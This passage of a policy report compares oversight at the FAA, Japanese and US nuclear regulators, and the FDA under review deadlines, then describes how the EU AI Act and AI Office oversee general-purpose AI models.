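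Delegated staff also need enough independence to say no. They should not approve their own designs, and they need direct contact with the regulator and a quick response when they report pressure. The expert panel that the FAA convened under the 2020 law interviewed employees at six Boeing locations, and some delegated staff doubted that the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. Scheduling inspections in advance can also help. When Boeing did the final inspections, it could submit an aircraft at any time and leave its staff little time before delivery. The FAA removed much of this pressure by requiring appointments for its own inspections. AI developers that test their own models face a similar conflict between checking carefully and meeting a release date. Outside evaluators working inside the company would be less exposed to this conflict only if the company could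 not dismiss them or cut off their access.

The regulator must also keep enough experts to recognise a bad assessment, which gets harder the longer it goes without doing assessments itself. It must be able to take the work back, as the FAA did with airworthiness certificates, and to set out in advance what the firm must achieve to get it back. The inspector general recommended such criteria in 2024, and the FAA agreed to develop them.

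## Nuclear safety oversight in Japan and the United States

Before 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), lacked the expertise and independence to challenge the companies it oversaw. It knew that a large tsunami could disable the Fukushima Daiichi plant, but it never made the operator prepare for one. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened its rules after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down in 1979 and kept most of them for over four decades. Its critics think this strictness did great harm.

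### Japan before the Fukushima accident

Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Japan had developed nuclear power faster after the 1970s oil shocks to secure its energy supply, so a NISA official who delayed a reactor was obstructing the ministry's policy.

In 2006 a separate advisory body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, issued stricter earthquake guidelines, and NISA told operators to check their existing plants against them by June 2009. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran Fukushima Daiichi, submitted an interim report on one of the plant's six reactors in March 2008. NISA accepted it, although it covered only the reactor building and seven of many important pieces of safety equipment. TEPCO knew by then that the guidelines would require many reinforcements, and it privately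 moved its deadline to January 2016. NISA knew about the delay but did not demand faster work. When the earthquake struck in March 2011, TEPCO had not reinforced any of the three reactors that melted down. This account comes from the National Diet of Japan's *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012), whose investigators had legal powers to demand documents and interviewed 1,167 people.

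The warnings about tsunamis were just as clear. TEPCO originally designed the plant for a tsunami of 3.1 metres, and in 2002 it raised the estimate to 5.7 metres using a method from the Japan Society of Civil Engineers. In 2008 its engineers applied a government assessment of offshore earthquakes and calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres. The ground around the reactors that later melted down was 10 metres above sea level. Managers asked the society to study the question further and built no new defences in the meantime. TEPCO gave NISA the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later a tsunami flooded the site to about 14 metres above sea level and destroyed most of the backup power.

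The danger was less obvious than it can seem. Seismologists disagreed about the 2008 estimate, and Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable to evacuees. It reasoned that the actual earthquake was much larger than the predicted one and sent water from a different direction, so a sea wall built for the prediction would probably have failed. But there were much cheaper options than a sea wall, such as watertight rooms or a generator on higher ground. The Diet's investigators also thought the accident might have been prevented by emergency measures that the United States had ordered after the September 2001 attacks, but NISA never passed these on to TEPCO.

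The investigators concluded that NISA's lack of expertise had led to regulatory capture. When regulators planned a new rule, they asked what the operators intended to do. They told operators not to plan for a long loss of all power, then asked them to write the justification for leaving it out. Precautions against severe accidents were voluntary. When regulators considered making them compulsory in 2010, the industry's federation lobbied to slow them down because it wanted to avoid lawsuits and expensive changes to existing reactors.

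Complacency made this worse, because officials had committed themselves to the idea that nuclear plants were safe, and a demanding new rule would have looked like an admission that they were not. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, who chaired the investigation, also blamed Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. This is the least convincing part of the report, because American officials made a similar mistake in 2001. The regulator's position inside a ministry with a competing goal is a better explanation. It is also more relevant to AI, because the US unit that tests frontier models belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists largely to promote American business.

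### Japan's regulator since 2012

In September 2012 Japan replaced NISA with the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which is attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, and the law restricts staff transfers back to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2013 the NRA made precautions against severe accidents compulsory and applied its new standards to existing reactors, which had to pass a review before restarting.

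Japan had 54 reactors before the accident. By the end of 2024, operators had asked the NRA to review 27, including two still under construction. The NRA had approved 17, and 14 were running again.

The NRA's only refusal was for Tsuruga 2, on the Sea of Japan coast, in November 2024. Japanese rules forbid important reactor buildings above an active fault, and the NRA decided that the operator, the Japan Atomic Power Company, had not ruled one out. The NRA had earlier interrupted the review because the company had rewritten geological data in its application. The NRA treated missing proof of safety as a reason to refuse, whereas NISA had let TEPCO leave work unfinished for years.

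Japan has loosened its rules on how long reactors may run. After the Fukushima accident, parliament set a limit of 40 years, with one possible extension of 20. A 2023 law, fully in force since June 2025, stops counting time that a reactor spent shut down for reasons such as safety reviews or court orders. A reactor that was idle for ten years for such reasons could therefore run until 70 years after it first started. The law also gave the economy ministry the decision on the limit. The NRA must still approve each reactor's plan for managing ageing, at 30 years and at least every ten years after that.

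The NRA's commissioners voted four to one to accept the change. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding justified it and that a longer safety review would now let a reactor run to a greater age. The government argues that some parts wear less while a reactor is idle, and that inspections are a better guide to a reactor's condition than its age. That may be true of replaceable parts, but operators can't replace the reactor vessel, and wiring and concrete also age during a shutdown.

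The NRA's technical reviews have therefore stayed strict for more than a decade, but the laws around them have become less strict. The NRA's independence from the economy ministry helped, as did its power to apply new standards to old reactors. It also had outside support, since operators by custom seek a prefectural governor's consent before restarting a reactor, and courts have stopped some reactors even after the NRA approved them. Public memory of the accident has probably helped too, so this support may weaken as the memory fades.

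### The United States after Three Mile Island

Congress had separated promotion from regulation much earlier. It set up the NRC in 1975 because people worried that the previous agency was too involved in promoting the industry (Kaufman, 2025, *Resignation of a top US nuclear regulator seen as an attack*). The Three Mile Island accident four years later had very minor health effects, but it frightened the public and exposed poor training and confusing controls. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for several months. It then required better control rooms, more operator training and emergency plans for the surrounding area, and expanded a programme that stationed inspectors permanently at plants. The companies also founded their own inspection body, because an accident at one plant could threaten all of them.

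By the late 1990s the NRC was instead under pressure to ease its oversight. Electricity markets were becoming more competitive, and operators complained that inspectors spent too much time on trivial paperwork violations. In 1998 Senator Pete Domenici, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the NRC's budget, threatened to cut it by about a third unless the agency changed its approach.

In 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which concentrates inspections on what contributes most to accident risk. Plants report performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, and inspectors carry out a standard set of checks. The NRC gives each problem a colour based partly on how much it raises the yearly chance of damage to the reactor core. Green means an increase of less than one in a million, and red means more than one in ten thousand. Plants with worse results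 get more inspections.

The new system was partly a correction to the earlier ratings, which had relied heavily on managers' judgement. It gave operators and the public a clearer idea of why a plant was receiving more attention. Its weakness was that the NRC could only score problems that somebody had noticed and understood.

### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio had good scores under this system. Early in 2001, workers at another plant discovered cracks around tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack grew far enough, a tube could shoot out and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC pressed the most vulnerable plants to check for cracks by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until its refueling shutdown at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut down the plant, but their managers agreed to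 let it run until 16 February.

In March 2002, workers repairing the tubes found a hole in the lid about the size of an American football. Leaking water containing boric acid had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick held back the cooling water, which was at about 150 times atmospheric pressure.

The postponement lasted less than seven weeks, and the corrosion had been going on for years, so an inspection in December would have found most of the same damage. The failure to recognise earlier signs had lasted longer. Photographs from the 2000 refuelling showed rust-coloured deposits running down from the lid. But the postponement still shows how the NRC made decisions. Its inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown, and that it seemed to want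 absolute proof of a safety problem before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman disputed these conclusions. If they are correct, NRC staff faced the same obstacle as the Federal Reserve's examiners, who had to gather more and more evidence before they could act.

The reactor stayed shut for two years, which cost FirstEnergy about $600 million. The NRC fined the company $5.45 million, the agency's largest fine at the time, and ordered regular inspections of reactor lids across the country. In this case, a near miss was enough to strengthen oversight that had weakened.

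The American response to Fukushima was more mixed. In 2012 the NRC ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power, for instance with portable pumps and generators. Plants also had to reassess their flood and earthquake risks using newer methods. But in 2019 the commissioners voted three to two against a general requirement to protect the emergency equipment from floods and earthquakes as severe as the updated estimates.

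### The charge of endless tightening

Many supporters of nuclear power mainly fault the NRC for the reactors the country never built. President Trump makes this argument in Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025). Between 1954 and 1978, the United States authorised 133 reactors that companies later completed. Only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. Trump argues that the NRC tried to protect people from the most remote risks while ignoring the harms of doing so, including pollution from other power sources. Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest American operator of nuclear plants, complained of "answering silly questions, not the important ones" (NBC Los Angeles, *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*).

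Critics of the radiation rules often object to two ideas behind them. The first, the linear no-threshold model, assumes that harm is proportional to dose, even at very low doses. If 100 units of radiation raise a person's cancer risk by 1 percentage point, one unit would raise it by 0.01 points. The second is that plants should keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable". No dose is completely safe under the model, so a regulator can always ask for a further reduction if the plant can afford it. Critics worry that when better technology makes reactors cheaper, the regulator will consider more precautions reasonable and the savings will disappear.

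This could make people less safe overall. Suppose a rule would prevent one death a decade at a nuclear plant but makes the plant too expensive to build, and the coal plant built instead kills 50 people a decade through air pollution. The rule would cause a net 49 extra deaths a decade, but the nuclear regulator would have a perfect record and no reason to notice, because the deaths would occur in another industry.

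The evidence that regulation was the main obstacle is weaker. Utilities were already cancelling orders in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became expensive. More recently, nuclear plants have struggled to compete with cheap natural gas. Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), which is sympathetic to the critics, reports that in 2007 the NRC was preparing for applications for 29 new reactors. The NRC hired many more staff, but most of the reactors were never built. It took nearly four years to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, and building them took more than a decade. Regulation can slow construction too, but the licence review took less than half of the total time.

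American nuclear regulation has also loosened in some ways. Since the 1980s, the NRC has generally had to show that a new requirement for an existing plant would improve safety substantially and justify its cost. It introduced a lighter inspection system in 2000 and has let most reactors run for 60 years instead of 40.

The dispute about radiation is harder to settle. In the order, Trump says that the linear model lacks a sound scientific basis. According to the National Diet of Japan, scientists have no widely accepted threshold for long-term harm from low doses, and the international consensus is that risk rises in proportion to dose. Effects at very low doses are too small to measure reliably, so choosing a model is partly a decision about how cautious to be. Reviewing the limits is reasonable, but uncertainty about the model does not show that low doses are harmless.

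### The overhaul since 2025

In May 2025, Trump signed an executive order requiring the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to keep existing ones running within a year. The NRC charges companies for each hour of review, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping those fees. It also calls for staff cuts, a less burdensome inspection programme and a revision of all the agency's regulations by November 2026.

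The NRC has finished parts of this. Its March 2026 rule for advanced reactors omits the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", although the NRC's general radiation standards still apply (Campbell, 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*). GAO (2026), Congress's audit agency, reports that the NRC has set the fee caps. In October the NRC let applicants reuse test data from reactors built for the energy and defence departments. Some commenters feared that this would weaken independent review, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule*, and the NRC added a clause confirming that its safety standards had not changed. The largest package, a 553-page proposal from July, is running late. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commissioners to consider the final version around the end of the year or early in 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*.

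A rule published in November 2026 directly reduces monitoring. An independent committee of experts has advised on reactor safety since 1957. Under the rule, it would no longer routinely review applications to extend a reactor's licence or assess the NRC's safety research every three years. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) puts the saving at less than $400,000 a year. The committee's chairman said the rule reflects its mission, and the NRC can still ask for particular reviews. But the saving is far smaller than the cost of a problem like the one at Davis-Besse.

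The NRC's staff fell by 16% between July 2024 and June 2026, from 2,957 to 2,477, according to GAO figures reported by Freedom Bunker. Only four people were dismissed, and about nine in ten departures were retirements or resignations. Most of the officials and outside parties that GAO interviewed were not worried about safety. The loss of experience may matter more than the number of people who left. FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* reports that Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks". The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports advanced reactors, called the departures "highly concerning". The proposed 2027 budget would cut another 196 positions.

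So far the NRC has still worked faster. It approved construction of a new type of small reactor in 14 months, four months ahead of schedule. NRC officials estimate that new methods could reduce staffing needs by about 300 positions. Even with that reduction and no increase in applications, the agency's net loss of 480 people would leave it about 180 short, assuming it had the right number in 2024. EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency* records Crowell's warning that the NRC had been handling applications almost one at a time and would find it harder to meet its deadlines when several arrived together.

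The NRC has also lost some of its independence. Trump fired one of its commissioners in June 2025, and the White House can now review its safety rules before they take effect. In an executive order, he told the agency to make "facilitating nuclear power" part of its mission, citing a 2024 law in which Congress told the NRC not to restrict nuclear energy unnecessarily. Japan separated promoting nuclear power from regulating its safety after Fukushima, and the United States is now bringing the two closer together. The NRC still has far more expertise than NISA had, but that expertise will do little for safety if staff expect their superiors to overrule them.

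The clearest reduction in oversight would come from a proposal to cut yearly inspection hours at operating plants by 40%. Nilsen (2026), in *Trump has undermined the agency*, reports that hours would fall by 56% for emergency preparedness, 48% for security and 30% for reactor safety. Inspectors stationed at the plants would stay. The proposal still needed the commissioners' approval in March 2026. Jeremy Groom, a senior NRC official, defended it, saying that inspections in areas such as security and radiation protection "don't yield a lot of findings" because operators now manage these areas well.

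He may be right, but operators may also manage them well because they expect inspections. An NRC spokesperson said the agency could adjust the hours later if safety performance changed. But inspectors with fewer hours would find fewer problems even if the plants were no safer. To avoid mistaking this for an improvement, the NRC could keep the full programme at a random sample of plants and compare their results with those of the rest.

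## Drug approval in the United States under fees and deadlines

The nuclear regulator's new deadlines, enforced by capping its fees, resemble an arrangement the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked under since 1992. The FDA decides which medicines companies may sell in the United States. Companies help pay for its reviews, and in return it promises to finish most of them by a target date. Patients now get new drugs sooner, but reviewers approve many drugs just before the target date, and those drugs seem to have more safety problems later.

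### How reviews became slow

Congress first required companies to submit evidence of a new drug's safety in 1938, after a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. The FDA then had 60 days to block a drug, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes a similar approval system for frontier AI. In 1962, after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress extended the review period to 180 days and required trials showing that drugs worked.

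Harvard News Office (2008) reports that the FDA approved most drugs within a few months in the late 1950s, but reviews slowed as it added new procedures. By 1991 the average review took 33 months. The 180-day limit did little to prevent the delays, because the FDA lost nothing by exceeding it. From the 1970s, critics complained less about the drugs the FDA rejected than about how long it took to approve the others.

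If a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, approving it 14 months late leads to nearly 1,200 avoidable deaths. Most of these patients never learn that a drug could have saved them, so they put no pressure on the regulator. AIDS patients were an exception, because they were well organised and knew which treatments the FDA was reviewing.

### The bargain of 1992

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, companies pay fees and the FDA uses the money to hire reviewers. In exchange, the agency agreed to decide on 90% of applications by a target date. The target was six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement over existing treatments, and 12 months for standard ones. In 1997 the standard target fell to 10 months.

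No law compels the FDA to meet these targets, as KFF Health News notes in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. But the agency could lose tens of millions of dollars in fees, and therefore staff, if it misses them, according to Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, although this period includes the decade before the Act. The average review time fell to 19 months by 2001. Fees also help the agency keep pace with its workload, because more applications bring in more money.

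### Approvals just before the deadline

Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting for a decision. After 1992, priority drugs were about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, after the deadline had passed, the chance had dropped about twelvefold. No such peak existed before the Act. Approvals of standard drugs first peaked in the twelfth month, then in the tenth after the target changed, a shift that is hard to explain except by the deadline.

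This bunching would be harmless if reviewers were only finishing paperwork. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compares drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. It counts how many the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew for safety reasons and how many received a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. One of the near-deadline drugs was Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because it increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

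The FDA objected almost immediately, saying it could not replicate the numbers, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety* reported that the agency's own figures showed somewhat more withdrawals among drugs approved near their deadlines, but that the difference was not statistically significant. Carpenter admitted that his team had missed four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many too. He released the data and published a correction in July 2008. The table uses the figures in KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, with odds ratios calculated from the rounded percentages.

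| Version | Severe safety problem, near-deadline drugs | Severe safety problem, other drugs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2008 | 14% | 3% | about 5.3 |
| Corrected, July 2008 | 15% of 88 | 5% of 226 | about 3.4 |

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 15% chance means odds of 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18. An odds ratio of 3.4 means the drugs approved near the deadline had 3.4 times the odds of a severe problem.

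The link remained after the correction but was over a third weaker. It also rests on few cases. About 13 of the near-deadline drugs had severe problems, compared with the four or five expected from the rate among other drugs, a difference of roughly nine drugs in 13 years. Reclassifying a handful could change the result considerably, and the two sides evidently classified drugs differently. An FDA official said that the vast majority of new drugs were approved at or just before the deadline, compared with only 28% in the corrected data.

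The 2012 study repeated the comparison with 337 drugs and adjusted for the disease, the company's experience, the year and the drug's novelty. Near-deadline drugs had 3.3 times the odds of a new black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. Both estimates are highly uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals, calculated from the published standard errors, of about 1.2 to 8.7 for warnings and 1.5 to 32 for withdrawals. Withdrawals are a particularly unreliable measure because they are rare and can depend on things other than safety, according to *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*.

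This version was also disputed by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, one of them an FDA economist who had challenged the first study. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they report clear errors in the data and obvious confounding factors that the analysis left out. After making their own corrections, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant.

Later research supports Carpenter's side, though with a smaller effect. A 2017 study in the medical journal *JAMA* followed 222 drugs and biological products approved between 2001 and 2010. According to the abstract in PCOM Library's *Hot Topics*, those approved near a deadline had 1.9 times the rate of later safety events, with a confidence interval from 1.19 to 3.05. Some of these products were probably in Carpenter's data too, so the studies are not fully independent, but the *JAMA* result makes the link harder to attribute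 to one team's coding errors.

### Does haste cause the harm?

Difficult drugs may take longer to review. Early approvals would then be mostly easy cases, and drugs still under review near the deadline would be riskier however carefully reviewers examined them. The *JAMA* study found fewer safety events among drugs with the shortest reviews, which fits this explanation. Carpenter and colleagues compared similar drugs to reduce the problem, but acknowledge they cannot rule out other differences.

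Calendar dates provide a better test because they don't depend on how hard a drug is to judge. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before major national holidays. Drugs approved in these periods had significantly more reported harm, including deaths, and the link was strongest for the most hurried reviews. Regulators still choose which drugs to finish before a holiday, so the test isn't perfect, but it makes haste a more plausible cause of the harm.

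It is also fairly clear that haste would harm drug labelling, internal debate and outside consultation. Reviewers usually settle a drug's label, including its warnings, at the end of the process. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of too little time to debate applications, and the inspectors were concerned that the agency rushed to finalise labels. Carpenter and colleagues also found that the FDA consulted its outside advisory committees less often on drugs under deadlines. A missed target is immediately visible, unlike a poor decision, which may take years to come to light, if it ever does.

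Janet Woodcock, then the FDA's head of drugs, answered, "FDA won't approve a drug if we are not ready." The FDA can also meet a target by refusing a drug. This puts it in a much stronger position than government AI testers, who may get only a short time with a model and cannot stop its release. But refusing a drug that needs only another month of work harms patients too. Carpenter's data include only approved drugs, so they cannot show how often this happened.

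A later warning does not prove that reviewers made a mistake. If a side effect strikes one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives the drug to 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one case. Even a perfect review would miss many such problems, so comparing warning rates between drugs approved near a deadline and other drugs is more useful than counting all warnings.

### Weighing speed against harm

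A count of safety problems leaves out the people who benefited from getting a drug earlier. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated both the benefits and the harms in dollars. Summarising the results elsewhere, Philipson says that faster reviews were worth $18 billion to $31 billion to society, while the loss of safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. Even the lowest estimate of the gain exceeds the highest estimate of the cost, though by only $1.4 billion.

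Philipson and Carpenter could both be right. Hiring reviewers and setting targets may have helped patients overall, while the sudden penalty for missing a date led to some bad decisions. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines may have had a positive net effect, but they argue that some of the harm fell on the patients the deadlines were supposed to help. They quote an AIDS activist who regretted helping to bring toxic drugs to market without rigorous evidence that they worked.

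If both are right, the remedy is to keep the reviewers and loosen the deadline. The FDA began to relax its adherence to the targets in 2008. When Congress renewed the programme in 2012, the ten-month clock for wholly new drugs was changed to start only after a 60-day initial check, giving reviewers about two more months. The FDA then met its targets at very high rates for years. Missed dates later became common again, and Covid-19 accounted for only some of them, according to Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal*.

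### Who pays the reviewers

By 2008, fees covered about half of the $680 million that the FDA spent on reviewing new drugs. The fees protect reviewers' jobs when Congress wants to save money. They cannot fully replace public funding, because the FDA may collect them only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a minimum.

The drawback is that the industry helps to set the terms. The programme expires every five years, and before each renewal FDA officials negotiate the next set of targets with drug companies, then send the agreement to Congress. Patient groups take part in separate consultations. If Congress let the programme lapse, the FDA would have to lay off reviewers, so the agency needs a deal and Congress has little time to rewrite one. The companies owe the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, but the negotiations give them influence over how fast reviews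 should be and what the agency spends the money on.

The 2012 change shows that renewals can also give reviewers more time. Companies have reason to want this, since a refusal caused by an unanswered question hurts them more than a short delay. But a public safety agency shouldn't depend on the industry's interests being compatible with good review. This dependence could be worse in AI, where a few developers would pay most of the fees and each could threaten a large share of the regulator's income.

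### Staff cuts and faster reviews since 2025

Fees protect the FDA from a shortage of money, but they did not stop the government from cutting its staff. In March 2025 the health department announced it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, close to a fifth of the workforce. It said the cuts would spare drug reviewers and inspectors, but reviewers also rely on colleagues who write guidance, organise meetings and maintain records, so their work can slow even if they keep their jobs.

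In June 2025 the FDA announced national priority vouchers, which aim to shorten a review from 10–12 months to one or two. The agency awards them to companies whose products serve goals such as meeting an unmet medical need or moving manufacturing to the United States. Quickly reviewed drugs had a good safety record in the *JAMA* study, but they may have been quick to review because they were easy to judge, so that record is little reassurance about vouchers. The agency chooses voucher drugs for their importance to the government, and a new kind of treatment may be both important and hard to judge. Much will depend on whether reviewers who find a problem can miss the target without being penalised.

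Any loss of safety will be slow to appear. In the *JAMA* study, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, published in January 2026, followed 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved on early evidence such as shrinking tumours. The agency later took safety action on 36 of them, with a median delay of 2.2 years. Most of these actions were new warnings, and only two drugs left the market for safety reasons. If drugs approved in late 2025 follow either pattern, most of the first safety actions would come in 2028 or later.

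Until then, the number of reviews finished on time is weak evidence about safety. Better early signs would be how often the FDA consults outside advisers, how many factories it inspects, and whether approvals cluster more tightly before the new dates.

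## The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models

Under the European Union (EU) AI Act, developers must assess the risks of their own models, and the AI Office can check their work and penalise them for violations. Unlike the FDA with drugs, the EU does not approve models before release. The developers' duties began in August 2025, a year before the AI Office gained the power to enforce them. In its first four months with that power, the office sent requests for information but announced no fines.

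### What developers must do

The Act covers "general-purpose" models, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can perform many different tasks. Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those that could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add others. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the dangers that developers must address, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Developers must test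 for these risks and reduce them, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and the hardware it runs on.

Developers who release a model under an open licence must still meet these stricter duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. This grace period matters less for frontier models than for most products, because developers replace them quickly.

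Most of the duties are the kind of principles that Schuett and colleagues recommend starting with. A code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the EU in July 2025, makes them more specific. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter, which covers only models with systemic risk, calls for each developer to write a safety framework that sets out the risks it tests for and what it will do at each risk level. It also calls for developers to report to the AI Office the results of assessing each model against that framework.

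Signing the code is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign the code, but the Act still binds both companies in full.

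This is a form of delegation that goes further than the FAA's delegation to Boeing. The FAA could withhold a certificate until it was satisfied, whereas an AI developer can release a model without the AI Office's approval. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, worry that giving developers so much discretion could weaken the limits on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. They also argue that the Act assumes a model's risks stay fairly stable after release, which is less true of agents.

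### A year of duties without powers

Between August 2025 and August 2026, the AI Office could not compel developers to answer questions. It relied on discussions with developers about how to improve their risk assessments, which the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues.

The Commission also planned to use alerts from a panel of independent scientists to monitor models during that year (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap*). But it did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, ten months into the twelve-month enforcement gap (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*).

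Officials also depended on companies' goodwill for access to models. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI offered the Commission such access. Anthropic was meanwhile under pressure to give EU institutions access to Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities. It declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic later offered the agency access to Mythos, at a time the company chose.

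### The steps open to the AI Office

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has had five main tools, which Mondaq and Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) describe:

1. **Information request.** The office can demand documents and other information. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.
2. **Evaluation.** If the information is insufficient, the office can test the model itself and require the developer to provide access. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel.
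3. **Corrective measures.** The office can require the developer to comply with the Act or reduce a risk.
4. **Market restriction.** In serious cases, it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or have the developer withdraw it.
5. **Fine.** The Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The office does not have to go through every step first, because it can fine a developer solely for ignoring an information request or giving a misleading answer.

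Losing access to the European market could cost a large developer far more than a fine, as the production limit probably did for Boeing. But withdrawing a model would also hurt the European businesses that use it, so the Commission may be reluctant to order a withdrawal.

The office has sources of information besides what developers tell it. Companies that build on a model can file complaints against its developer, and employees can report violations through a confidential whistleblower channel.

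### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, mainly relaxed rules for AI systems with high-risk uses, not rules for frontier models. It postponed the duties for systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit scoring by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Both dates are fixed, so a further delay would require another law. The package also simplified paperwork for smaller companies and softened the duty to train staff in using AI.

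Other parts made the Act stricter. From 2 December 2026 it bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The Legal 500 explains that a developer can break these rules without intending its product for that use, if such images are a foreseeable and easily reproduced result and the developer lacks adequate safeguards.

The AI Office also gained sole responsibility for many AI systems, such as chatbots, that run on their maker's own model. For these systems it can inspect premises, interview people and impose penalties that keep growing until the company complies.

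The Legal 500's account of the package lists no change to the duties of frontier developers, and the power to fine them took effect on the original date. The rules for the models themselves therefore stayed equally strict on paper, while the AI Office gained more power over products built on them. It is less clear whether the new inspection powers would help officials examine a model that a developer has not yet turned into a product, because Mondaq describes those powers as applying to AI systems.

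Unlike the cuts at the Federal Reserve and the proposed cuts at the NRC, the Omnibus did not reduce monitoring. Its main risk to oversight of frontier models is that it gave the AI Office more products to supervise, so monitoring could decline relative to the office's workload if the office does not also get more staff.

### How many people do the work

Reports of the AI Office's size differ mainly because they count different groups. In early June 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff. Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 worked in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. In late July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates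 models had 36 people. Two days later, Soares reported a Commission official's figures for the office and two of its six teams.

| Date in 2026 | Whole office | AI safety | Regulation and compliance | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early June | Over 140 | Over 40 | Not given | Virkkunen |
| 28 July | Not given | 36 | Not given | Stan |
| 30 July | 145 | 38 | 34 | Commission official, in Soares |

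The safety figures differ so little that vacancies or different ways of counting could explain the gap. They do not show that the unit shrank over the summer, and two months is too short to establish a trend.

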